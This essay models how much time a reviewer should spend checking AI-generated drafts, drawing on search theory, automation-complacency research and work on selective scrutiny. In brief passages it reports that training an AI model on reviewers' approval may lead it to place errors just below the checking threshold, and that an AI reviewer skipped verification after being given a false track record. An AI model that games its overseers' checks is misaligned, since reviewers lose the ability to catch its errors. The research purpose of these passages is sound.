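| 5 minutes | 0.85% | 4.3 minutes | 81 |
| 10 minutes | 1.69% | 1.7 minutes | 161 |
| 15 minutes | 2.54% | none | 190 |

If typical-looking errors take 15 minutes to find, the error rate of typical drafts is below the threshold for checking, and the reviewer should not check them at all. The same is true for any time above 11.8 minutes. In this model, the difficulty of catching typical-looking errors, which critics of light checking often stress, is a reason to spend less time looking for them, because each minute finds fewer.

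Errors in unread typical drafts still lose an average of 12 minutes per draft, or 1,900 hours across all 9,500. When reading is slow, making the errors easier to find is a much better remedy than reading more. If the AI system put a link to the source beside each figure and the mean search time dropped from 15 minutes to 5, the expected loss per typical draft would fall from 12 minutes to 9.5, even counting the 4.3 minutes the reviewer would now spend. Lijo predicts that making drafts easier to verify reduces both escaped errors and total time, but he hasn't tested it.

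If odd-looking errors are much easier to find, the reviewer may need to spend longer on typical drafts than on odd ones. Suppose she finds odd-looking errors in half a minute on average, while errors in typical drafts still take 5 minutes. She should then spend 2.7 minutes on each odd draft and 4.3 minutes on each typical one, even though the typical draft is ten times less likely to be wrong. With the other numbers unchanged, typical drafts need more time whenever odd-looking errors take less than about 50 seconds to find on average.

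The harm can differ between the groups too. If an error in a typical-looking draft does 1,200 minutes of harm instead of 600, the threshold for a search time of 15 minutes falls from 2.54% to 1.26%, and the best checking time for a typical draft rises from zero to 6.9 minutes. So the case for checking typical drafts less is only as good as the estimates of search time and harm for each group, which people rarely have.

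Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, shows how little is known about these quantities in law. To decide how far to rely on an AI tool, a lawyer needs to know how often it fails (q), how bad the failures are (c) and how hard they are to detect (κ). The studies that Williams found measured only q, for particular tools at one point in time. In one of them, commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. If those rates still held, the missing numbers would hardly matter, because with c − R at 590 minutes, a 17% error rate justifies checking unless an error takes more than 100 minutes to find. For a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, whether to check depends heavily on c and κ.

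### Errors of omission

Williams also separates errors in a document's text from errors of omission. A reviewer can check an invented citation or a misquoted judgment against a legal database. But if the draft omits a governing decision, nothing in it points to the missing case. Williams argues that the only way to find it is to redo the research, so reviewing the output can't be enough even in principle.

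This may be a little too strong, because an expert's knowledge of what ought to be there, or a good checklist, can make some gaps visible to someone who reads only the draft. One of Williams's examples is a New York judge who complained that AI-written filings omit the appellate decisions that control the case. The judge presumably noticed because of already knowing which decisions those were. A reader without that knowledge could study the filing closely and still miss the omission.

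Bartolucci and Vivo's model can account for such errors because it allows for a fraction that no amount of review can catch. If half of the errors in typical drafts are omissions of this kind, the reviewer can find errors in only 1% of those drafts. That is barely above the threshold of 0.85%, so the best checking time falls from 4.3 minutes to about 50 seconds, and she misses 176 of the 190 errors. If omissions make up more than about 58% of the errors, she shouldn't read typical drafts at all.

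She could redo the work instead. Lijo's one-page brief takes 90 minutes by hand. If redoing it is certain to reveal an omission, it is worthwhile when the chance that something important is missing is above 90 ÷ 590, or about 15%. Some odd-looking drafts might exceed that threshold, but drafts that are wrong 2% of the time are far below it. Ahuja reaches a similar conclusion about whole categories of work. An AI tool is worthwhile even if a person reviews everything, provided that checking takes much less effort than producing the output, as when someone compares extracted fields with a document. The tool isn't worthwhile if checking takes nearly as much effort as making the judgment.

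Omissions therefore make it harder to blame missed errors on complacency. The New York court rules that Williams examined tell people to "carefully review" AI-assisted filings, but a lawyer can do so for an hour with no chance of finding a case that the AI left out. To find it, she would need to search the case law separately or use a second system that looks for gaps, like the AI reviewer that restored the missing findings in Shin's radiology cases.

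### Other ways of finding errors

Koopman's law also assumes that the chance of finding an error stays constant during the search. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought this fairly realistic for many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" in others, and extended the theory to other detection curves. The assumption could easily be unrealistic for reading a document too. The chance may fall as the reviewer finds the easy errors and the hard ones remain, or rise as the reviewer comes to understand the document.

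Lijo tried both possibilities and found that the best time no longer grows in step with the logarithm of the error rate, and that the rate of escaped errors is no longer the same for every draft. The table shows the running example with curves of the same two shapes (Weibull distributions with shape 0.5 and 2), and adds a reviewer who ticks off a fixed list of items. The mean search time is 5 minutes in every row.

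| Chance of finding the error as the search goes on | Best time, typical draft | Best time, odd draft | Typical drafts that go out wrong | Odd drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (Koopman) | 4.3 min | 15.8 min | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| Falls | 2.2 min | 13.5 min | 0.79% | 1.97% |
| Rises | 7.3 min | 11.9 min | 0.37% | 0.23% |
| Fixed list, finished after 10 minutes | 10 min | 10 min | 0% | 0% |

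Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, the best checking time never falls as the believed error rate rises. If odd drafts are believed to contain more errors, they should therefore get at least as much checking time as typical ones. The proof assumes the same detection curve and costs for both groups, and that assumption fails when errors in odd drafts are easier to spot.

The size of the difference depends heavily on the curve, and in the last row the difference disappears. A reviewer who compares nine figures with nine lines in a filing finds errors at a steady rate until she finishes the ninth, when there is nothing left to find, so she should either check everything or check nothing. She should check every draft in full as long as its error rate is above 10 ÷ 590, or 1.7%. Typical drafts at 2% just qualify, but if their error rate were 1.5%, she should skip them completely. Much document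 checking is more like this task than like an open-ended search, and for such work there is little reason to spend a few minutes on each typical draft as a compromise.

Another of Lijo's assumptions makes little difference. If the reviewer instead stops as soon as she finds an error, the best plan allows up to 4.4 minutes for a typical draft and 16.9 for an odd one, close to the original answer. Under this plan, slightly fewer odd drafts than typical ones go out with errors, because a long search that finds nothing is evidence that the draft is correct.

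### When the queue is long

So far, the calculation counts a minute of checking as one minute, even when it delays a busy queue. Bartolucci and Vivo account for that delay by multiplying the reviewer's time by a factor, θ, which rises with congestion. The threshold becomes θ × κ ÷ (c − R), where κ is the mean search time (in their paper, κ is the inverse, a rate). Lijo's version is the case in which θ equals one.

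If θ doubles in the running example, the threshold rises to 1.69%. The best reading time falls by 3.5 minutes for both kinds of draft, from 15.8 to 12.3 for odd drafts and from 4.3 to 0.8 for typical ones. If congestion raises θ to 2.4, the reviewer should skip typical drafts entirely but still read odd ones.

Bartolucci and Vivo also work out what sets the price of reviewing. Longer reviews lengthen the queue, which raises the price, and a higher price shortens reviews, so they look for the price at which these effects balance. In their example, a reviewer needs half an hour on average to find an error. When risky drafts become more common but the arrival rate stays the same, the price rises from 0.43 to 1.32 and the threshold from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a perceived risk of 30%, which would have received about 31 minutes of review, now gets none because the other drafts have become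 riskier.

Bartolucci and Vivo keep the harm from an escaped error fixed while the value of reviewer time rises, but part of that harm is rework by the same team, which averages 1.5 hours per escaped error in the example. If the team's time is now three times as valuable, the harm from that rework triples too. If all of the harm were the same team's time in the same busy period, both sides of the comparison would rise together and the threshold wouldn't move. A long queue is therefore a good reason to check less only to the extent that the harm falls on other people, or on the same team in a quieter week.

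Their own results on waiting times strengthen this doubt. In another of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI help it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of the drafts need long repairs, which brings the average to 0.85 hours. Although this average is lower, tasks wait longer than before unless more than about 0.76 of them arrive per hour, because each long repair delays every task behind it. In a queue like that, the harm from an escaped error includes these delays as well as the hours spent fixing it.

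Who bears the harm also matters. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much work to give an AI system and how carefully to verify it, and shows that delegating can benefit the worker while harming the institution. Small changes in the worker's or the AI's ability can also make her abruptly stop verifying. The running example shows the same pattern. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of the 600 minutes, her own threshold is 10%, so she leaves all typical drafts unread and spends 3.5 minutes on each odd one. This is sensible for her but harms everyone who uses the drafts.

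Finally, the calculation assumes that changing the checking doesn't change where errors occur or how often. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that this is wrong for fraud, security and similar work, where an opponent who learns the threshold can place attacks just below it. They suggest making some of the checking unpredictable. Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that training an AI model on reviewers' approval can have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it.

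### Being unprepared on purpose

Economists have a similar result about people who prepare for crises. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events* models people who prepare for several contingencies but can process only so much information, so they choose what to ignore (economists call this rational inattention). In equilibrium, the probability of a contingency times the expected loss from bad decisions in it is the same for every contingency. If one event is a hundredth as likely as another, people prepare so little for it that their expected loss when it happens is a hundred times as large.

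The reviewer who follows the best plan behaves in much the same way. She misses 42% of the errors in typical drafts and 4% of the errors in odd ones, but odd drafts are wrong about ten times as often, so the risk of an undetected error is the same in each. Someone who looked only at the wrong drafts would miss this and conclude that a typical look fools her badly.

In the earlier *Inattention to Rare Events*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt asked why people had been so unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In their model, people prepare least for events that are unlikely and require a response unrelated to the usual one, especially when people do better by acting as others do. Preparing so little may make sense for each person but still be too little for society, so they also studied whether a social planner would want people to prepare more.

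## What separates efficient checking from complacency

Even a reviewer who follows the best plan in the running example lets some errors through, most of them in typical-looking drafts. An investigator who traced one of these errors back to her would find that she had spent about four minutes on the draft. She would not have been complacent, even if he thought so, because longer checks would have taken more time than they saved.

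### Why a missed error proves little

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected to research on complacency in 2000, arguing that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal operator would have looked, and then showing that the real one looked less often. Even an ideal operator misses some events, because she can't watch everything at once. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". In 2003 Moray called operators complacent if they look less often than the best rate, sceptical if they look more often, and "eutactic" if they look at the best rate.

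SKYbrary, an aviation reference site, makes the same argument in *Complacency* (2024). Complacency concerns how often someone looks, but noticing a signal also depends on how clear it is and how much evidence the person wants before acting. An operator can therefore look often enough and still miss a faint signal.

Outcomes can mislead in the other direction too. If a reviewer leaves 20 typical drafts unread, there is a 67% chance that all 20 are correct and nobody complains. A reviewer who spends the optimal time checking each one still misses at least one error in about 16% of such batches.

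Aerossurance reports that when Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents among track workers back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, at 75%. Aerossurance also raises the possibility that the term was a convenient label. Accident investigators usually have only bad outcomes to work with, so their files leave out workers who took the same care and had no accident.

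Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that definitions of complacency tend to share three features: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard or optimal rate, and the system performs observably worse as a result. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues define it in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* as "sub-optimal monitoring". If the standard is the best use of time, the third feature is unnecessary, because a reviewer who should have read those 20 drafts was complacent even if all of them turned out to be right.

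All of these definitions need a best rate of checking for comparison. SKYbrary says that this rate is very hard to define rigorously, and even that this makes defective monitoring impossible to establish. That goes too far for checking drafts, where a team can estimate the error rate, the search time and the harm from errors. But early research on monitoring shows that the best rate is hard to define.

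### Watching dials

*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), a report for NASA, starts from the fact that people can't look at two instruments at once if they are far apart. Someone watching several dials has to look at them in turn, so there should be a rate at which each dial needs checking. John Senders took that rate from a theorem in signal processing. To reconstruct a wave from separate measurements, you need at least two measurements per cycle, so a pointer whose fastest movement repeats W times a second needs 2W looks a second.

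*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how well people matched this standard. In one experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. Their looks per second rose almost perfectly linearly with W, with a slope of 2.44 where the theorem predicts 2. In four later experiments, five high-school students watched six dials. Looks per second also rose linearly with W, but the slope was only 0.61.

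The line fitted to the later experiments implies that the students looked at the slowest dial too often, about once every 5 seconds when once every 17 seconds would have been enough. They looked at the fastest dial too rarely, about once every 2 seconds when it needed one look every second.

However, a person who can see a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only half as many looks. By that standard, the students watched the fastest dial almost exactly as often as they should have. So even in a laboratory, with five trained people and six known signals, whether someone counts as complacent can depend on what we assume a person takes in at a glance.

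Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and modern eye-tracking equipment, and got results close to the original ones. The chance that a student looked at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed, so students didn't look at fixed intervals. A reviewer who decides how much to check an output by how it looks uses a cue in a similar way.

### Do reliable systems need fewer looks?

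Senders's rate depends on how quickly a dial changes, not on how often it shows a fault. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, reached a similar result for automated tasks. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and used a cost function to score how operators divided their attention. The best sampling strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was.

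Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) take the opposite view in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*. They write that the larger the share of critical events an alarm system reports, the less its operators need to watch the underlying data. The search model of checking leads to a similar conclusion, since it gives a draft less time when its error rate is lower.

Either view can be right, depending on how the harm from a fault builds up. Suppose a fault is visible for 10 seconds, after which it is too late to act. A glance takes one second away from other work, and a missed fault wastes 600 seconds. Glancing every 10 seconds catches every fault, and glancing every 20 seconds catches half. Each glance covers a separate 10-second stretch, so all glances are equally valuable.

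If a fault occurs every 5 minutes, a glance has a 3.3% chance of catching one and saves 20 seconds on average. If one occurs every 50 minutes, a glance saves 2 seconds on average. Both savings exceed the one second a glance takes, so the operator should glance every 10 seconds in either case, even though the second system is ten times more reliable. Reliability affects this choice only when faults come less than once in 100 minutes, and then the operator should stop looking altogether.

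Now suppose that there is no deadline and that each fault does *h* seconds of harm for every second it goes unnoticed. If a look takes *a* seconds and λ faults occur per second, the operator should wait √(2*a* ÷ (λ*h*)) seconds between looks. A system that fails a quarter as often needs half as many looks.

Reviewing documents can follow either pattern. An open-ended search resembles the second case, and working through a fixed list resembles the first.

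The choice of model affects how to judge an operator who checks a more reliable system less often. If the best checking rate is the same regardless of reliability, any drop below it is a shortfall, but if the best rate falls as reliability rises, a researcher has to show that the operator cut back too much.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to data from earlier experiments and found that participants monitored automation less efficiently when its reliability was constant and high. These participants became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency as the explanation. This is good evidence against the idea that operators grow steadily more careless as they get used to a system. But operators who are improving can still be checking too little, so the trend doesn't settle whether these participants checked at the best rate.

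Other studies judge operators by the failures they miss, a measure Moray and Inagaki objected to. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which the automation was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. People using more reliable automation detected fewer of the failures it missed, and experience over three sessions of about 100 minutes didn't help. However, in a meta-analysis of 22 studies, Wickens and Dixon found that the person and the automation together detected more events when the automation was more reliable.

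These findings are compatible, and neither proves complacency, since the best plan for the 10,000 drafts also misses a larger share of the errors in the safer group. The meta-analysis also found that when automation was less than about 70% reliable, people put so much effort into making up for its failures that they did worse than with no automation.

Onnasch and colleagues measured attention by tracking the eyes of 65 students doing three tasks at once. Four of the five groups had alarms for one task, which caught between 69% and 94% of the faults. Every group with alarms did better on that task than the group without them, and the group with the most reliable alarms did best. The group with the least reliable alarms needed extra attention to achieve its gain and did worse on another task.

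### Believing the wrong error rate

According to Aerossurance, the human-factors specialist Gemma Innes-Jones suggested in 2012 that investigators stop using the word "complacency" and ask how a person perceived a risk and how much of it they would tolerate. These questions can help explain why a reviewer checks too little. The reviewer may have a false belief about error rates, or may perceive the risk correctly but tolerate too much of it, perhaps because they ignore the harm or because it falls on somebody else.

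Take the false belief first, and suppose that the reviewer thinks errors are m times rarer than they are. This m is her over-trust factor. She stops checking when she believes that the remaining risk has fallen to the threshold q†, but the real risk at that point is m × q†. She has saved κ × ln(m) minutes of checking. In return she has let through an extra (m − 1) × q† errors per draft, each of which costs c − R more than an error she finds and repairs. Since q† is κ ÷ (c − R), the extra harm comes to κ × (m − 1) minutes. Lijo therefore gives her net loss per draft as

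κ × (m − 1 − ln m).

Setting m below one gives the loss from under-trust. The table uses a mean search time of 5 minutes.

| Size of the mistake | Loss if she believes errors are rarer than they are | Loss if she believes errors are commoner than they are |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.31κ (1.5 minutes) | 0.19κ (1.0 minute) |
| Factor of 5 | 2.4κ (12.0 minutes) | 0.81κ (4.0 minutes) |
| Factor of 10 | 6.7κ (33.5 minutes) | 1.4κ (7.0 minutes) |

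Over-trust is worse than under-trust because the harm from the extra errors it lets through grows in proportion to m, while the checking time that under-trust wastes grows only with the logarithm of m. Lijo concludes that if people are going to be wrong about an AI model, they should be "wrong in the paranoid direction".

That advice doesn't hold for typical drafts in the running example. The formula for over-trust applies only while the reviewer still does some checking. If she underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten, she checks only when the true rate is above 8.5%. The odd drafts, at 20%, are above that rate, but the typical drafts, at 2%, are not. She believes that 0.2% of typical drafts are wrong, which is below the 0.85% threshold for checking, so she doesn't check any of them. Her loss is κ × (q/q† − 1 − ln(q/q†)), or about 2.5 minutes per draft.

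This is also the most she can lose by over-trusting typical drafts, because once she has stopped checking, lowering her estimate of the error rate further changes nothing. If she instead believed that 20% of typical drafts were wrong, she would lose 7.0 minutes on each. For these drafts, an estimate more than about 3.3 times too high loses her more time than any amount of over-trust.

We can test for a false belief by telling the reviewer the true error rate and seeing whether her checking changes. Bagheri and Jamieson did something similar in a second study, *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004), when they told operators how the automation's reliability depended on context. In situations known to produce poor detection, these operators detected significantly more failures than participants in earlier experiments who had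 not been told this. This suggests a lack of information caused part of the earlier poor performance, although being told about reliability may simply have made people more alert.

Lijo ran a cleaner version of this test on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and an escaped error as 600, so a full check was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5%. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it looked up figures in all 40 briefs and no error escaped. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up no figures in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

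Given the false 3% error rate, the reviewer was right to skip the full check, and whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. In a third version, Lijo also told it to treat the track record as unverified, and in 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% error rate unverified and then checked nothing. The test covers one AI model and isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows how a false error rate alone can produce the behaviour that people call complacent.

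Suppose 2% of typical-looking drafts contain an error. If a reviewer carefully reads 50 of them, there is a 36% chance that none contains an error. If she then concludes that errors are rarer than 2%, she is unlucky rather than biased. "Bias" is a better word when someone's confidence goes well beyond the evidence, for example when they treat one uneventful experience, which is very weak evidence about a rare event, as proof of safety. Aerossurance describes a near miss near Doncaster in May 2015, when track workers who had walked back from a site while trains were running assumed that they could safely do so again after lunch.

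### Ignoring the stakes

A reviewer can know the error rate and still check too little where errors do the most harm. Suppose a missed error wastes 100 minutes in half of the typical drafts and 1,100 in the other half. The average is 600, so a reviewer who ignores the difference spends 4.3 minutes on every draft. She should skip the first half, where checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5.6%, and spend 7.4 minutes on each draft in the second, where that threshold is 0.46%.

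| Plan for the 9,500 typical drafts | Hours of checking | Escaped errors | Harm from escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 minutes on every draft | 680 | 81 | 805 hours |
| 7.4 minutes on high-stakes drafts, none on the rest | 583 | 117 | 558 hours |

The better plan takes less time and does less harm, but it lets more errors through, so a manager who counted escaped errors without weighing them by harm would prefer the worse plan.

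An organisation can test for this by changing the stakes while keeping the error rate and difficulty the same. A reviewer who responds correctly adds κ × ln(2), or about 3.5 minutes, each time c − R doubles. If her checking time doesn't change, she is ignoring the stakes.

Without such a test, it is easy to mistake other habits for attention to stakes. Eisma and colleagues recount a classic study in which Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked while landing. Fitts and colleagues concluded that the pilots looked most often at the most important instruments, but Moray suggested that they might have looked most often at the instruments that moved fastest. Fitts and colleagues hadn't recorded the pointers' movements, so nobody could check. Fleetwood later varied how many points people could earn for catching a fault on each dial and found that this affected how long they looked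 at each one, but each experiment had only five participants.

Whether ignoring the stakes is a bias depends partly on what the reviewer can see. If nothing in a draft shows whether it will go into a newsletter or a treatment plan, she can't adjust her checking, and the fault lies in the design of the system, as Moray and Inagaki warned. Even with that information, a rule that ignores the stakes can be sensible. In the example, such a rule loses 2.2 minutes per draft compared with the better plan, so it still makes sense if judging the stakes takes longer than that. A reviewer can fairly be called biased if she can tell the stakes at a glance and still ignores them.

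### When someone else pays

Finally, a reviewer can know the error rate and the stakes and still check too little because she bears only part of the harm. Suppose an escaped error loses the organisation 600 minutes but her only 100, mostly in apologies and corrections. Her own threshold is then 5 ÷ 90, or 5.6%, so she skips the typical drafts and spends 6.4 minutes on each odd one, compared with 15.8 in the best plan.

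If she checked a typical draft for the 4.3 minutes the organisation would want, she would be about 3.3 minutes worse off, while her colleagues would save about 5.8 minutes. Skipping the check is therefore rational for her, but the organisation loses the difference, 2.5 minutes per draft. It loses the same amount when a reviewer stops checking because she believes that only 0.2% of the drafts are wrong.

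A reviewer who bears 100 minutes of the harm allocates her checking exactly like one who bears all of it but believes errors are 6.6 times rarer than they are, so we can't tell them apart by their reading times alone. Lijo makes a similar point about an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time, compared with 38 minutes and 84.5% for those working without it. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may not have cared much about a wrong answer in an experiment. Lijo suggests telling participants the error rate or varying the stakes to find out.

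For a reviewer who bears only part of the harm, the useful test is to change how much of it she bears. If the organisation makes her bear the full 600 minutes, for example by sending her mistakes back to her to fix, she should start reading the typical drafts. Telling her the true error rate would not change what she reads, because she already knows it.

She has made no mistake in reasoning, so "bias" is the wrong word. Economists would call the harm to her colleagues an externality, because it falls on people who had no part in her decision. If she has promised to check on behalf of a patient or client, they could reasonably accuse her of breaking that promise. Judged by the organisation's costs, she is also complacent, but she isn't careless, so training her to be more careful would address the wrong problem. An organisation can behave in the same way if patients bear most of the harm from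 its errors. A reviewer who perfectly follows the plan that is best for the organisation then still checks too little for the patients.

A reviewer may also expect to lose more from an escaped error than the organisation would. If the blame she expects is as bad for her as losing 3,000 minutes, while the organisation would lose only 600, her threshold falls to 0.17% and she spends about 12 minutes on each typical draft. The organisation then loses 4.1 minutes per draft, which is more than it would lose if she never read them.

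## Looking harder at surprising results than at expected ones

The calculations so far weigh the minutes a reviewer spends on each draft against the harm she prevents. Philosophers have debated a similar habit in how people read evidence for and against their beliefs. Selective scrutiny, as they call it, means searching harder for flaws in surprising results than in expected ones. The argument for it resembles the case for reading typical drafts lightly. The main objection is that it causes a distortion that appears only when somebody adds up the results of many checks, so calculations that take drafts one at a time leave it out.

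### The argument in its favour

The dispute grew out of a 1979 experiment in which the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same set of studies, some suggesting that it deters murder and some suggesting that it doesn't. Each side ended up surer of its original view. The participants had closely examined the studies they disliked and found many flaws, and most of their criticisms were fair.

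Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, argues that looking harder at surprising results can be reasonable. He separates how long to examine a piece of evidence, which depends on what else a person has to do, from how much to believe it. Someone about to miss a flight has a good reason to stop thinking about an argument, but the flight gives her no reason to find the argument more convincing. On this view, selective scrutiny should be judged by whether it is a good use of time.

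Checking surprising results more closely is generally worthwhile only if they are wrong more often than expected ones, which they are when the reader's expectations are sound. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true, and studies of such claims reach the right answer 80% of the time. A study that supports the claim is then wrong 69% of the time, while a study that rejects it is wrong 2.7% of the time. But if claims of this kind are really true half of the time, both kinds of study are wrong equally often, and she has no reason to scrutinise one more than the other. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought their participants deserved criticism only to the extent that they had started out more certain than their evidence warranted.

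A check is also more likely to find a mistake among surprising results than among expected ones. Klayman and Ha gave a general reason for this in their 1987 work on how people test hypotheses. Suppose a rule flags scans that seem to show a fracture, fractures are rare, and the rule flags about as many scans as there are fractures. The number of scans it flags wrongly is then about the same as the number of fractures it misses. But there are far fewer flagged scans than unflagged ones, so someone who checks a flagged scan is much more likely to find a mistake.

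Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, adds that people find flaws more easily in evidence against their beliefs, partly because becoming convinced involves learning to answer objections. So even someone who thinks two studies are equally likely to be flawed could learn more by examining the one that contradicts their beliefs. In the search model, this is a reason to examine that study first, but not always for longer, since a quick search may be enough.

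Finally, Kelly distinguishes between assuming that an argument is flawed and finding the flaw. He imagines two versions of Cebes, who in Plato's *Phaedo* listens to Socrates argue that people have immortal souls. Both are sure that people don't have immortal souls. The first reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, and looks no further. The second suspects a flaw, studies the argument more closely than he otherwise would have, and finds a word used in two senses. Kelly faults only the first. The second has as good a reason to reject the argument as anyone else who found the flaw, whatever made him look.

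A reviewer who deletes a reported fracture because fractures are rare is like the Cebes who never looked. She would have a proper reason if she opened the scan and saw an intact bone.

Lord, Ross and Lepper were more lenient and did not object to people giving more credence to studies that fit a well-founded view. Kelly objects that a person's final beliefs would then depend on which evidence she happened to see first. The example with the 10% claim shows a related mistake. After one favourable study, the reader should think the claim 31% likely, which already accounts for the 69% chance that the study is wrong. If she dismisses the study as probably wrong and stays at 10%, she counts her doubt twice.

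Kelly also points to science, where researchers put far more effort into explaining anomalies than into finding new explanations for what an accepted theory already covers. He hesitates to call this habit unreasonable in an individual when it seems reasonable in scientists. But he grants that an accepted theory in a mature science may deserve more trust than any individual's view of the world. A reviewer's expectations may well be less reliable than such a theory.

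### Corrections that all run one way

When many people look harder at surprising results than at expected ones, new findings can end up too close to old ones. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), in *Blind analysis*, recall that Richard Feynman and others noticed that new estimates of physical constants were often closer to the published values than their margins of error would suggest.

Feynman's best-known example is Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge of the electron, which came out slightly too low. Later measurements rose gradually instead of jumping to the right value. Feynman thought this was because physicists who got a number well above Millikan's looked for and found a reason it might be wrong, while those who got a number close to his checked less carefully.

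Even an honest search can produce this effect. Suppose the true value of a constant is 10 and the published value is 9. Half of the laboratories have sound equipment and measure 10. A quarter have a fault that adds 2, so they measure 12, and a quarter have a fault that subtracts 2, so they measure 8. The average measurement is 10, which matches the true value.

Now suppose that a laboratory looks for faults only if its result is more than 1.5 away from the published 9. Those that measured 12 look, find the fault and correct their result to 10. Those that measured 8 don't look. The average falls to 9.5, halfway between the true value of 10 and the published 9, although every correction was right. In a passage quoted by Inside Higher Ed, MacCoun and Perlmutter list motives that distort what researchers infer from data, including the wish to avoid publishing "odd" results. In this example, the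 average shifts even if no laboratory has such a motive.

A hospital's totals can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a fracture. An AI system reports 35 of the fractures, misses the other 15 and reports 30 that don't exist. As in the earlier bone-scan example, the 65 fracture reports are the surprising ones, and the reviewer has time to open 65 scans. The table compares the result of opening those scans with the average result of opening 65 at random, assuming that she reads every scan she opens correctly.

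| | No checking | Opens the 65 surprising reports | Opens 65 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms left | 30 | 0 | 28 |
| Missed fractures left | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Wrong reports left | 45 | 15 | 42 |
| Reported fracture rate (true rate 5%) | 6.5% | 3.5% | 6.4% |

For catching errors in individual reports, her best choice is to open the surprising ones. Of the fracture reports, 46% are wrong, compared with 1.6% of the "no fracture" reports, so a fracture report is about 29 times as likely to contain an error. By opening only the fracture reports, she checks 6.5% of the scans and removes two-thirds of the errors.

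But the reported fracture rate is still off by 1.5 points, now too low instead of too high. At first, false alarms outnumbered missed fractures by 15, which made the rate too high. She has removed all of the false alarms, but the 15 missed fractures are still uncounted.

If the system had produced only 15 false alarms, the total would have been exactly right before she started, and her accurate corrections would have made it wrong. Catching every false alarm but no missed fractures improves the total only if there were more than twice as many false alarms as missed fractures.

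A wrong total does no harm if the hospital uses the reports only to treat these patients, but it matters if someone uses it to plan how many surgeons to hire or to find out whether a new drug weakens bones. If the reviewer bases her expectations on the corrected reports, she will also come to expect fractures in 3.5% of patients instead of 5%, which will make the next reported fracture look even odder. Kelly similarly warns that beliefs tend to act as "agents in their own confirmation".

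### Correcting for the rule

The natural reply is that someone who knows how the reviewer chose what to check can allow for it. Kelly agrees that they should. He imagines hearing about a man called Leopold only from an acquaintance who passes on the bad news and leaves out the good. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold at first, but not to keep the same opinion after learning that the acquaintance was leaving out the good news. Similarly, Kelly thinks that people who know about selective scrutiny should be less confident of the beliefs that have probably benefited from it, though he doesn't say how much less.

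The system finds 70% of fractures, so the scan figures can be corrected by dividing the 35 confirmed fractures by 0.7, which gives 50. But a planner can't make this correction without knowing which reports the reviewer opened, and she doesn't know that if she receives only the final figures. She also needs the 70%, which she can't work out from the 65 opened scans, because the system reported a fracture in every one of them and so they include none that it missed. If she used the result of a test in which the system had found 90% of fractures, she would estimate 39 fractures, or 3.9%. To get the right detection rate, someone has to open some "no fracture" scans, for example in a random audit.

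Comparisons over time need less information. If the system always finds 70% of fractures and the reviewer always removes the false alarms, the reported rate is 0.7 times the true one, so it doubles when fractures double. These comparisons become unreliable when the system changes. If an update lets it find 45 of the 50 fractures instead of 35, the reported rate rises from 3.5% to 4.5%, and someone who doesn't know about the update might conclude that fractures had become 29% more common.

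Even with a perfect correction to the total, the planner would know that about 15 of the 935 patients with "no fracture" reports have a broken bone, but not which ones.

Dorst doubts that knowing about one's own selective scrutiny is always enough to correct for it. On the standard view, which Kelly's reply relies on, people who fish with a wide-meshed net shouldn't be surprised to catch only big fish. They allow for the net, so on average their opinion doesn't change. Dorst answers with the example of Haley, who has seven seconds to find an English word that completes a string of letters and blanks. A fair coin decides whether there is such a word, and heads means there is. When there is one, she finds it half the time.

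If she finds a word, she should be certain of heads. If she doesn't, she can't be sure what to conclude, because she may have missed something obvious. Dorst suggests that her confidence in heads should fall from one-half to one-third when there is no word, but rise to two-thirds when there is a word she failed to find, because the letters contain subtle hints of it. Her confidence moves towards the truth in every case, but on average it rises from 50% to about 58%, and after many such strings she will be confident that most of the coins landed heads.

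Searching for a flaw in a study has the same structure. Dorst therefore concludes that each act of selective scrutiny can be the best step towards the truth at the time, even though someone choosing one policy for life would expect to be more accurate without it. In his simulations, two groups start out undecided and always examine the study they expect to learn most from. Each group is better at spotting flaws in studies on a different side of the question, and their opinions drift apart.

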